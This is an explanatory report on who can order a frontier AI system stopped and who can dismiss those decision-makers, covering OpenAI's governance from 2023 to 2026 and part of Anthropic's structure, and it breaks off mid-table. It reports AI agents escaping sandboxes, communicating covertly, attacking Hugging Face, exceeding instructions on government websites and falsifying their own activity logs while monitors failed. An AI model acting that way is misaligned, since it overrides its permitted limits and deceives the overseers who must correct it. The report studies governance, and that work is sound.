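# Who can switch off a frontier AI system, and who can remove the people who decide

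## What it means to hold the off switch, and why dismissal matters

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, together with the software and computers that run it. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop such systems and sell access to them over the internet, and many other firms build products and daily routines around them. A model can turn out to be dangerous only after release, when somebody finds a use for it that the developer's tests missed, or when it starts to act in ways nobody asked for. Someone may then want to stop it. The means of doing so is popularly called an "off switch" or "kill switch", and members of the US Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July 2026. In practice, the switch is an arrangement of people in which one person may decide on a stop, others carry it out, and someone else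 can often dismiss the person who decides.

### The right to order a stop and the means to carry it out

Off-switch authority is the recognised right to order others to limit, suspend, retrain or shut down a model. Shutdown capability is the technical means of doing so. In *The Law of Stop*, the law professor Perez (2026) treats the two as separate parts of any stopping mechanism. Older industries also divide the job of stopping. On a railway, a passenger may raise the alarm, but the driver brakes. In California's oil refineries, any employee may recommend a shutdown on safety grounds, but only the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. The state wrote that rule after a 2012 refinery fire in Richmond.

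With AI, the authority to order a shutdown is even more separate from the means to carry it out. An AI agent is a model that can act as well as answer, because it has access to tools such as a web browser or a payment account. The developer, the business that uses the agent and the operator of the data centre can each halt some of what it does, but according to Perez none of them can halt all of it. The available means also affect what an order does in practice. When the US government barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models in June 2026, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone.

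*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes technical control, meaning that someone can stop the system, from institutional control, meaning that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should be stopped. Institutional control depends on technical control but does not follow from it.

Perez has some evidence on whether authority or technical capacity is usually missing. He took about 1,400 reports of harm from the public AI Incident Database and kept 1,213 for analysis. In roughly 80% of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, what was missing varied with the kind of harm. In cases of deepfakes, fraud or biased risk scoring, somebody could have intervened but nobody had clear authority to. With vehicles, robots and other systems that acted physically or autonomously,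 the technical capacity was mostly absent. The contrast between kinds of harm is more reliable than the 80% figure, because two language models classified the reports and a database of harms will seldom include a system that somebody stopped in time. Businesses that run agents also seem to lack the means to stop them. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* cites a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals in which 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time. The survey was by Kiteworks, a software company that sells security products and so has an interest in a high figure.

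### The forms a stop can take

Full shutdown is the last of several options a developer has for a model already in use. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) gives an early list of these options. The table below draws on that list and adds retraining as a separate option.

| Form of stop | What the developer or operator does | Can they undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking users | Refuses service to certain people, or to everyone outside an approved list | Yes, by restoring the accounts |
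| Rationing use | Caps the number of requests, users or applications | Yes |
| Cutting computing power | Gives the model fewer machines, or disconnects those it runs on | Yes, while a copy of the model survives |
| Disabling one capability | Filters answers on a subject, or takes away a tool such as web browsing | Yes |
| Returning to an earlier version | Serves an older model in place of the current one | Yes, if the company keeps both |
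| Retraining | Alters the model itself so that it behaves differently | Only if the company kept the old version |
| Full shutdown | Withdraws the model from all users, and at the extreme destroys it | Withdrawal, yes; destruction, only by training again |

Retraining is the form that outsiders are least likely to notice. It changes a model's weights, the numbers the model acquired in training, but the model may keep the same name and users. Whoever can order retraining therefore decides how the system behaves, which is a larger power than deciding whether it runs. It is also hard to confirm that retraining has worked. O'Brien and colleagues point out that one common method, in which people rate a model's answers and training then favours the ones they prefer, steers the model away from dangerous output without removing the underlying ability. Going back to an earlier version may not help,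 because it may have the same fault. If a company cannot tell whether it does, O'Brien and colleagues suggest withdrawing several versions at once.

A company can restore a withdrawn model in minutes, but that does not undo the effects of the outage on its customers. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a full shutdown can break the applications built on a model and, in some industries, could lead to deaths. Early shutdowns were less disruptive. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days, before much depended on either.

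How a system is stopped also matters. A chemical plant controls heat and pressure while it runs, and cutting the power abruptly can cause the release the operators feared, so they shut it down in a set order. Perez sees a parallel in AI agents, because an agent that halts mid-job leaves behind scheduled tasks and sent instructions that somebody has to close one by one.

All the forms in the table assume that the developer or its data-centre supplier still controls the running copy. A user account restricts access only on a server that checks it. A filter works only where somebody has installed it, and retraining produces new weights but leaves every older copy unchanged. Because weights are computer files, anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model, whether the copy was stolen or the developer published it for download. O'Brien and colleagues therefore limit their proposals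 to models that the developer offers through its own interface, and call such restrictions largely unenforceable for open models. Rosenbacke and colleagues also see an institutional difficulty, because once the weights are public there is no company in which to place a supervisor.

A government could still target the machines. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward as long as they remain in data centres. If a system has spread, the government must first find the hardware it runs on. An executive at the security company Check Point went further, telling ITPro that AI is now on phones and laptops and that all of it would have to be found first. Small models can run on those devices, but the largest need racks of specialised chips. This narrows the search, though it does not help much if the racks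 are in a country that refuses to look for them.

### Ways of holding an office

The person with authority over the AI system holds a position, and positions differ in how easily someone else can take them away.

Removal at will is dismissal for any reason or none. A family, for example, can tell its babysitter on Friday not to come on Saturday without explaining why. A removal protection is any rule that limits who may dismiss an office-holder, on what grounds, or by what procedure. The most common is for-cause protection, which allows dismissal only on listed grounds such as neglect of duty or malfeasance (wrongdoing in office). Under such a rule, a school may dismiss a tenured teacher for hitting a pupil but not for giving the headmaster's son a low mark.

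A fixed term sets the date when a person's time in office ends. If a tennis club elects its treasurer for two years, members who dislike his budget must wait for the next election unless the club's rules let them vote him out sooner. Members of a staggered board come up for election in different years. If an allotment society has a committee of nine and fills three seats each spring, a faction that wins every vote needs two springs to gain a majority.

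Special share classes give some owners of a company more votes per share than others. Suppose a baker divides her business into 100 shares. She keeps 20 that carry ten votes each and sells 80 that carry one vote each. The buyers own 80% of the bakery, but she has 200 of the 280 votes, about 71%, so they cannot vote her off the board.

Congress combined these devices when it created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US regulator for competition and consumer protection. It gave the FTC five commissioners with seven-year terms, but set the first five terms at three, four, five, six and seven years so that the seats would fall vacant one at a time. It allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". An agency is called independent when the head of government cannot dismiss its leaders over policy.

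### Why the power to dismiss is a power to direct

In July 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt asked one of those commissioners, William Humphrey, to resign. Roosevelt wanted people of his own choosing and made no complaint about Humphrey's conduct. In a second letter, he wrote that their minds did not "go along together" on the commission's policies. Humphrey refused, and in October Roosevelt dismissed him, almost five years before his term ended. Humphrey died the following February, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. U. S.* (1935), the Supreme Court ruled for the estate. It reasoned that someone who holds office only as long as another person wishes "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will.

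The Court overruled the decision in June 2026, but on constitutional grounds that do not affect the observation about human behaviour. That observation holds even if nobody loses a job, because an official who knows that a refusal will end in dismissal has a reason to find out what the superior wants and do it. If the official still refuses, the superior appoints somebody who will comply. Either way, the superior determines whether the model is switched off, so a chart showing who holds formal authority over it will mislead anyone who does not also ask who can dismiss that person.

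This is usually true, but not always. Dismissal takes time, attracts attention and requires a willing successor, whereas a stop may take minutes. An official who expects to be dismissed can still shut a model down first, and the superior must then find someone to turn it back on. But an official who wants to keep a dangerous model switched off has to remain in office to do it. Protection can also come too late. Humphrey's estate won only back pay, more than a year and a half after his dismissal.

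Control over money can substitute for the power to dismiss. Rosenbacke and colleagues test a supervisor's independence by asking who can fire the supervisor "and who pays the pension". A company that cannot dismiss its outside inspector but pays the inspector's fees still has a good deal of influence over the inspector.

Protecting officials from dismissal may make them independent, but it also makes them less accountable. The fullest recent statement of this problem is the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), which ended for-cause protection for FTC commissioners. The majority reasons that officials answer to the President because he can remove them, and the President answers to the voters. If he cannot remove an official, it argues, the public does not know whom to punish when things go wrong. The majority cites Alexander Hamilton's warning that an executive of several people tends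 "to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". It adds a more practical objection, that an agency shielded from the President often becomes more subservient to Congress and so is no more independent than before.

The same argument applies to companies and to AI. Someone who holds the off switch and is protected from dismissal keeps that power even after stopping a harmless model out of excessive caution or letting a harmful one run. The counter-argument is that accountability to a superior does little good when the superior has an interest in the wrong decision, such as a chief executive with a product to launch. Whether the protection is worthwhile depends on whose misjudgement is the greater risk and whether anyone else can correct it.

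Independence does not guarantee action either. Rosenbacke and colleagues recall that the Swiss financial regulator voiced concerns about the bank Credit Suisse for years and used many of its broad powers, but never used the strongest ones before the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Two ways to be wrong

Anyone who holds an off switch can fail to stop a dangerous system or stop a safe one. Perez finds both mistakes in the use of the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell at the foot of an escalator in a Boston-area station and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes and none pressed the button. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority had once worried about needless stops, so it didn't publicise its buttons in case pranksters pressed them and made riders fall. It put up prominent signs only after an escalator had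 strangled someone.

Reducing one error tends to increase the other. For example, a conspicuous button attracts pranksters as well as rescuers. Training and a duty to act don't solve the problem. Perez cites a study of airline pilots which found that they break off an unstable landing approach about 3% of the time, although the rules require them to do so every time. Stopping an AI model by mistake does more damage as businesses come to rely on that model. The public-sector technology chief of the security company Illumio told ITPro that work built around a model could be disrupted overnight if somebody triggered a switch too aggressively or without clear standards.

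The number of people who must agree to a stop also shifts the balance between missed stops and mistaken ones. As an illustration, three people each hold a key and judge independently. Each uses the key with probability 0.9 when a stop is needed and with probability 0.05 when it is not. These figures are hypothetical, and nobody has measured such rates for AI.

| Rule | Needed stops missed | False stops |
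|---|---|---|
| Any one key suffices | 0.1% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| All three must agree | 27.1% | 0.01% |
| One person can replace all three at will | 10% | 5% |

If any one key suffices, a needed stop fails only when all three people miss the danger, a probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%. But a single mistaken press is enough to stop a safe system, and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%. If all three keys are required, false stops become very rare, because three people must make the same mistake at once, but more than a quarter of needed stops fail because at least one of the three misses the danger.

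Which rule is best depends on how much harm each error does. If dangerous and safe occasions are equally common, moving from two keys to one is worthwhile only if a missed stop does more than about five times the harm of a false one. If only one occasion in a hundred is dangerous, the ratio has to be about 500. Those who fear catastrophe from AI would say that a missed stop is easily that harmful. Rocket launches follow the same logic. As Rosenbacke and colleagues note, one "no-go" from any station holds the launch, because a delay does far less harm than losing a rocket.

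The last row of the table concerns dismissal. If one person can replace all three key-holders at will, they press when that person wants them to. The voting rule still formally applies, but the error rates become those of a single judgement, with 10% of needed stops missed and 5% false stops. Both rates are worse than under two out of three, so the loss of independence here reduces both caution and continuity rather than trading one for the other.

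A superior may not need to control all three keys, depending on how many are required to stop the system. If any one key is enough, the superior needs one compliant key-holder to force a stop and three to prevent one. If all three must agree, the superior needs three to force a stop but only one to prevent it. If two must agree, the superior needs two for either outcome, so protecting two of the three posts keeps the superior from controlling the decision through the third.

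The illustration depends heavily on independence of judgement, which is harder to secure than independence of office. Three well-protected people who read the same report will tend to make the same mistake. An AI system under scrutiny can also tamper with the report, so it may be false. Rosenbacke and colleagues mention a case from July 2026 in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI falsified their own activity logs. In practice, several key-holders who rely on one such log provide no more protection than a single key-holder would.

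### Four questions for every switch

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, criticize lawmakers who want kill switches for leaving it unclear who would use them, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. Perez also asks what evidence is sufficient and whose knowledge counts. Neither list includes dismissal of the people who decide, which can override the answers to all the other questions. Four questions cover dismissal as well, and they apply equally to company boards and government departments. Perez describes an ordinary case from US workplace safety law that shows how they work, in which an inspector finds an imminent danger in a factory.

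1. Who may order the stop? The inspector may not. The Secretary of Labor has to ask a federal court, and the judge gives the order.
2. Who carries it out? The factory's own staff do, and the law lets them wind the work down in a safe and orderly way.
3. Who can remove either of them? The President can dismiss the Secretary at will, and so has a say in whether the request ever reaches the court. He cannot dismiss the judge. The employer can dismiss the staff, within the limits of employment law.
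4. Who reviews the decision, and when? The judge examines the evidence before the factory stops, and a higher court can reverse the order later. Under an emergency order, a binding government instruction to limit or stop a model that takes effect before any court has ruled on it, the first independent review comes when the system is already off.

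## OpenAI: from the failed dismissal of 2023 to the pauses of 2026

In November 2023, OpenAI's board had the legal power to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, and nobody outside the board could remove its directors. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were gone. OpenAI has since restructured on terms agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. In 2026 it paused work on new models several times, which gives some evidence of who can order a halt there now.

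### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI has no agreed definition, but it usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In 2019 OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, and the nonprofit's board controlled both. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to the business but had little say over the directors, as Bloomberg Law reported at the time.

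Three of the board's six members were co-founders of OpenAI: Altman, Greg Brockman, who was president and chaired the board, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, came from outside the company. A majority of directors could add or remove members, and *Non-profit motives*, an article from the days after the crisis, describes the board as "answerable only to itself". According to AIPressRoom's *How OpenAI's Bizarre Structure Gave 4 People the Power*, a repost of a WIRED article, the bylaws let directors remove any colleague at any time, "with or without cause". Sutskever and the three outside directors together had the four votes needed for a majority.

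Brockman did not know about the meeting, although as chair he would normally have called it. In a statement published the same day, the board announced that Altman would leave his job and his board seat and that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, would act as chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). The board's stated reason was that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Fortune (2023) noted that they gave no details. The directors also removed Brockman from the board, and he promptly resigned from the company.

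Murati then pushed the board to take both men back. On 19 November the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming company Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, a contemporary account of the shake-up, Shear also resisted the board, threatening to resign unless it gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

Meanwhile Microsoft had offered Altman a job. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed an open letter threatening to follow him unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Some investors considered suing the directors, according to a Reuters report cited in the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, advocates and a former OpenAI employee against the company's later restructuring. By the night of 21 November the board had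 agreed to Altman's return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo was the only one of the six to keep his seat. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software firm Salesforce, was among the new directors.

### Why a board with full legal power lost

No court overturned the dismissal, and the directors kept their authority throughout, but they ran out of people who would carry out their decisions. The board appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and neither stood by the dismissal. The employees had no formal vote, but they could leave, and Microsoft's offer meant they would lose little by leaving. In practice, this gave them the power to remove the board, though no document granted it.

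A board that wanted only to halt OpenAI's work might have let the employees leave. But much of the work would then have resumed at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no control over it.

Observers have drawn two different lessons. One is that the structure failed. The nonprofit's control was supposed to let OpenAI resist investors who preferred quick profit to safe AGI, and *Non-profit motives* concludes that this now "seems unworkable". Ann Lipton, a law professor at Tulane University, told Bloomberg Law that the split structure might appeal less to large investors afterwards. There is a good case for this view, because the nonprofit depended on the business for money and staff, and many of the staff held shares in the business. They were reportedly about to sell some of those shares in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion. The board was legally independent of investors,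 but it still depended on employees whose interests had come close to those of the investors.

The WIRED article took a more favorable view of the structure, saying the board had arguably functioned as intended because it acted independently of the business and for the sake of the mission. That is a fair description of the vote, but the dismissal lasted only five days, so it was a weak safeguard.

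The other lesson is that the directors gave too little reason for the dismissal, though they seem to have had more to say. In May 2026 Toner testified in a lawsuit that Elon Musk, another co-founder, had brought against OpenAI. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she told jurors the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and described this as part of a pattern of secrecy, dishonesty and resistance to oversight. ChatGPT came out a year before the dismissal, so the directors could have told Shear and the staff about this in November 2023.

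Other testimony at the trial blamed bad legal advice, but experts consulted for *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* (Atkins, 2026) thought poor governance was the more likely cause. The law offers no obvious remedy. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) explains that Delaware's duty of care requires directors, including those of nonprofits, to be reasonably informed when they decide. The duty doesn't oblige them to persuade anyone else.

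The lack of reasons probably explains the speed of the collapse better than the structure does, because even the interim chief executive the board had chosen asked for evidence and threatened to leave without it. It is much less certain that a full explanation would have saved the decision, since Microsoft's offer and the employees' shares would still have been there. The structure also contributed to the lack of reasons, because the bylaws allowed removal without cause and the directors never had to prepare a case before they voted. A for-cause rule would have made Altman harder to dismiss, but it would also have forced the directors to write down grounds they could have shown to his successor.

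The 2023 dispute was about dismissing a person, and ChatGPT kept running throughout. The episode is therefore evidence about the power to dismiss people, and only indirectly about the power to stop a model.

### Who can remove whom since October 2025

Altman's return did not settle who should control OpenAI in the long run. The company later proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit, and under state law the attorney general represents its beneficiaries, in this case "all of humanity". Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed for changes, and in October 2025 both agreed not to object to a revised plan.

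Under that plan, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. Directors of such a company must by law balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. But on safety and security issues, the Group's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

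The Foundation controls the Group through a special class of shares. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), it alone appoints the Group's directors as long as it holds those shares. It can also dismiss directors, but Not For Private Gain points to a clause in the Group's certificate of incorporation that lets shareholders remove them too.

| Post | Who can remove the holder | Conditions |
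|---|---|---|
| Director of OpenAI Group | The Foundation's board | At any time |
| Director of OpenAI Group | The Group's shareholders | A two-thirds vote; shareholders other than the Foundation can remove at most a third of the board in twelve months |
| Chief executive | The Group's directors | Two-thirds of those who are not employees |
| Member of the Safety and Security Committee | Presumably the Foundation's board | The agreement with California sets none |
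| Director of the Foundation | Fellow directors | In 2023, a simple majority, with or without cause |

The shareholders' power to remove directors is hard to use. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the restructuring closed, the Foundation owned 26% of the Group, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors the remaining 47%. If votes follow shares, the outside owners have 74% between them and need 66.7%, so holders of nine-tenths of their shares would have to agree. The Foundation cannot block a removal vote alone, because that would take more than a third of the shares. On a board of nine, the outside owners could remove three directors a year, but the Foundation would choose the replacements. The threat of removal may still matter to a director who is considering voting against the investors.

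The two-thirds rule for removing the chief executive is new and responds fairly directly to 2023, when a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) reports the rule from an analysis by David Schizer, a Columbia law professor who testified for Musk's side in the case. The Group's board had nine members in September 2026, of whom only Altman was an employee. Two-thirds of the other eight means six votes, so any three of them can keep him in office. The Foundation's board could replace Group directors first to get around this, but almost the same people sit on both boards.

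The main weakness of this arrangement is that nine of the Foundation's ten directors also govern the Group. The exception is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. The Foundation can dismiss the Group's directors, but most of the people who would make that decision are those directors themselves. Anthropic gives a comparable power to an outside trust. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way "to avoid fragmented governance". Not For Private Gain replies that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the business, the Foundation's power over it is "effectively meaningless". The attorneys general required OpenAI to appoint, by late October 2026, a second director who serves only the Foundation. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), OpenAI had not named one as of September, and the two directors it added in July joined both boards.

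### What the Safety and Security Committee may halt

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by Kolter, has the most explicit stopping power. It had four members in late 2025, according to The Independent's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, and Altman had left it the year before, which observers saw as a step towards independence. The committee can require safety measures up to and including "halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The memorandum with California also provides for a contract, which OpenAI has not published, that gives the committee an effective right of approval over the Group's actions on safety and security.

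Neither attorney general's terms mention withdrawing a model that customers already use, or stopping a training run. The committee oversees "model development and deployment", so a broad reading of its power to require safety measures could cover both. On a narrow reading, it can only halt a release before the model becomes public. The unpublished contract may settle which reading is correct.

The memorandum does not protect the committee's members from removal either. The chair must be a Foundation director who does not sit on the Group's board, which limits who could succeed Kolter but does not prevent Kolter's removal. If the 2023 bylaws still govern removal, a majority of the Foundation's directors could remove him as a director for any reason. Every other Foundation director also sits on the Group's board.

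The two states might not hear about it in advance. California receives notice of any material change to the committee's authority, but the clause does not cover a change in its membership. The state also receives at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a change of control over the Group, a change to the Group's mission, a reduction in the Foundation's special rights, or a move of either headquarters out of the state. Delaware receives advance notice of "significant changes in corporate governance", which might or might not include a new committee. Notice alone does not let either state block a change, but Bonta's office can hire experts at the Foundation's expense and take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and the attorneys general can act if Foundation directors breach their duties. The attorneys general can check slow changes to the structure, but they would be too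 late to affect a decision about a model made over a weekend.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. His testimony counts against Weissman's claim, though it is hard to say how much without knowing which models the committee delayed, or for how long. Management may also have accepted the delays because they had little effect on the business.

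The committee's resources are another reason for doubt. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them supervise the Group. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the Group is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a grantmaking organisation. The Foundation also stands to receive more shares if the Group's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this could lead the committee to favour speed.

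### The decision chain in the Preparedness Framework

Most decisions about a model start inside the company, under the Preparedness Framework, rather than with the committee. The framework is OpenAI's policy for judging when a model is too dangerous to release or develop further without stronger safeguards. The version in force in September 2026 dates from April 2025.

Staff first test a model for dangerous abilities in areas such as biology and cyber-attack. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's internal safety leaders, then judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient, and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership accepts or rejects it. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result and can step in afterwards. Because the advisers work for the company, the leadership they advise also controls their careers.

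The framework predates the restructuring and leaves out the committee's power to halt a release that the thresholds would permit. OpenAI's later post, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), describes the chain of review in looser terms. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release, but OpenAI writes that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. If "may" means that review is optional, somebody in management chooses which decisions reach the advisory group and the committee.

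The policy is also voluntary. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's AI safety law and the EU's code of practice. Breaching that framework can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation in California. Not For Private Gain considers it weaker because it does not assign these judgements to the Safety Advisory Group and mostly leaves out models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI can therefore abandon the more demanding procedure more easily than the weaker one.

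The people who run the procedure have also been changing. The head of safety systems announced his departure in July 2026. The *Financial Times* then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team that month. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be unable to communicate with one another and confined to sandboxes, which are sealed computing environments without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 joined the attack, running code on Hugging Face's servers, stealing credentials and copying private code. They also gained administrator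 access to some of OpenAI's own systems.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before the attack. Not For Private Gain assembled the following sequence of events from the company's reports and from press coverage.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| From 12 May | Exchanged messages across sandboxes on an improvised board | One team noticed, but did not understand what it meant |
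| 27 June | Behaved suspiciously during an evaluation | Responders traced the activity to the evaluation and advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| 4 July | Crashed an internal server | Repaired it and, as a side effect, wiped the message board |
| 7 July | Found another way to communicate within days | Resumed the cyber evaluations |
| Mid-July | Attacked Hugging Face over a weekend, with more than 17,000 separate actions | Did not realise for about a week that its own models were responsible |
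| 21 July | | Disclosed its models' role, five days after Hugging Face had reported the attack |

The clearest missed chance to stop was on 27 June. The technical means existed, but the staff responders looking at the problem, who were well below the board, judged that they did not need to use them. The resumption on 7 July was also the company's decision, but no public account names the person who approved it. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the committee heard about the earlier escapes or had any part in the decisions before the attack. OpenAI has said only that the committee would oversee the investigation afterwards.

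Not For Private Gain conclude that the attack was foreseeable and avoidable. They are campaigners writing with hindsight, which makes warning signs easier to spot. Anthropic and Meta models also got into other organisations' systems during tests, so OpenAI's structure can hardly be the whole explanation. But supervision clearly failed at OpenAI, which acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident".

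A power to halt releases would not have helped the committee, because the agents did their damage during training and testing, before any release. The committee could have used its wider power over development only if somebody had told it what was happening, and the staff who would have done so did not understand it themselves. OpenAI has since tightened its technical controls by training frontier models without live internet access and monitoring every internal use in which a model has tools. The break-in also prompted a bill on emergency shutdown powers.

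### The pauses of August and September, and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next large model, Astra, raised the same concern more strongly. In August the company announced that Astra might have reached the Critical level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that a model at this level can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

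OpenAI paused some of its frontier training, Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, and kept many Astra workloads on hold until they met stricter security rules. It also promised to rewrite its Preparedness Framework and introduced new monitoring with a computing overhead of about 20%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Accepting that overhead suggests that the company was serious. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August and confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical.

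Not For Private Gain summarises the framework as saying that OpenAI should stop developing a model further once it reaches the Critical level, and should update the framework with suitable safeguards before any model gets there. OpenAI had not published that update when it classed Astra as Critical, so outsiders had no earlier standard to hold the company to. Its safeguards may well have been good, but it devised them as it went along and judged for itself that they were sufficient.

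The second pause came in late September. OpenAI disclosed that some agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation, and it stopped training its most advanced models. It promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). On 28 September, after its researchers raised concerns, the company announced that it would also hold back a successor model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, that the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour, and that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* also describes the decision as OpenAI's own.

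None of these accounts identifies who made the final decision. Press reports attribute the August and September pauses to "OpenAI". Jain, a manager, publicly explained the GPT-6.1 Astra decision but did not claim to have made it. In its November post, OpenAI writes that "we" are pausing training and holding models back, and names no committee, board or executive. Management most likely made all three decisions, since the Preparedness Framework gives such decisions to management in the first instance and Altman was publicly calling for a slowdown.

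The committee may still have been involved. If it had asked for GPT-6.1 Astra to be held back, the public would probably not know. In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, citing the confidentiality of its proceedings. He disclosed the two formal delays six months later, but did so in court testimony.

The pauses show that OpenAI can stop expensive work on its own models and will sometimes do so without a government order. They show less about what would happen in a disagreement. When the board and the chief executive disagreed in 2023, the board used its formal authority to dismiss him, but he was back in less than a week. The people at the top seem to have agreed about the 2026 pauses, and there is no report that a director, an investor or Microsoft tried to overrule any of the three decisions or dismiss the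 people behind them. The committee's independence would face a real test if it refused a release that management was counting on for the company's revenue, and then refused again after management had answered its first objections.

### What a stock-market listing could change

Such a conflict may become more likely if OpenAI sells shares to the public. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially filed for a listing but had not set a date. Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public* reports that the company also said some of its plans were "likely easier as a private company". By August its finance chief was telling employees that OpenAI would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

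OpenAI has announced no change to the Foundation's powers for the listing. Not For Private Gain has asked it to confirm that the Foundation will keep its special shares and that the committee's contractual rights will survive. The special shares have some protection. The Foundation must approve any new class of shares with a vote on directors, with a narrow exception for acquisitions, and California must receive 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a charter change that weakens the Foundation's rights. But the memorandum also lets the Foundation's board give up the special shares altogether, and nine of the ten people who would vote on that also run the business. The committee's contract has less protection, because OpenAI only has to send California any material amendment "promptly", which could mean after it has taken effect.

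A listing could also shift the balance among shareholders without any change to the rules, because every new share that the Foundation does not buy reduces its percentage. Not For Private Gain estimates that a fundraising round in March 2026 may already have reduced the Foundation's stake from 26% to about 22%. At 22%, investors who wanted to remove a director would need the votes of about 86% of the shares outside the Foundation, down from 90%. That threshold is still high, but it falls a little with each such fundraising round.

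## Anthropic: a trust that elects and removes most of the board

Anthropic went public before OpenAI, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026), the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, and they opened at $111.50.

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, in 2021. Like OpenAI's business, it is a public benefit corporation, but an outside group of trustees with no financial stake in the company, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects and can remove four of its seven directors. The trust does not run the company and cannot dismiss its chief executive, Dario Amodei. If the trustees wanted to stop a model that Amodei wanted to keep running, they would have to work through the directors.

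### Five classes of shares

Nobody can vote out Anthropic's board by buying most of its shares, as they usually could at an ordinary company, because the right to vote and the right to profits often belong to different people. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes five classes of shares from the prospectus that Anthropic filed with the US securities regulator in October 2026.

| Class | Who holds it | Voting power | Economic rights |
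|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One vote per share; together 49.9% on general matters | Yes |
| F | Founder LLC, a company belonging to the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
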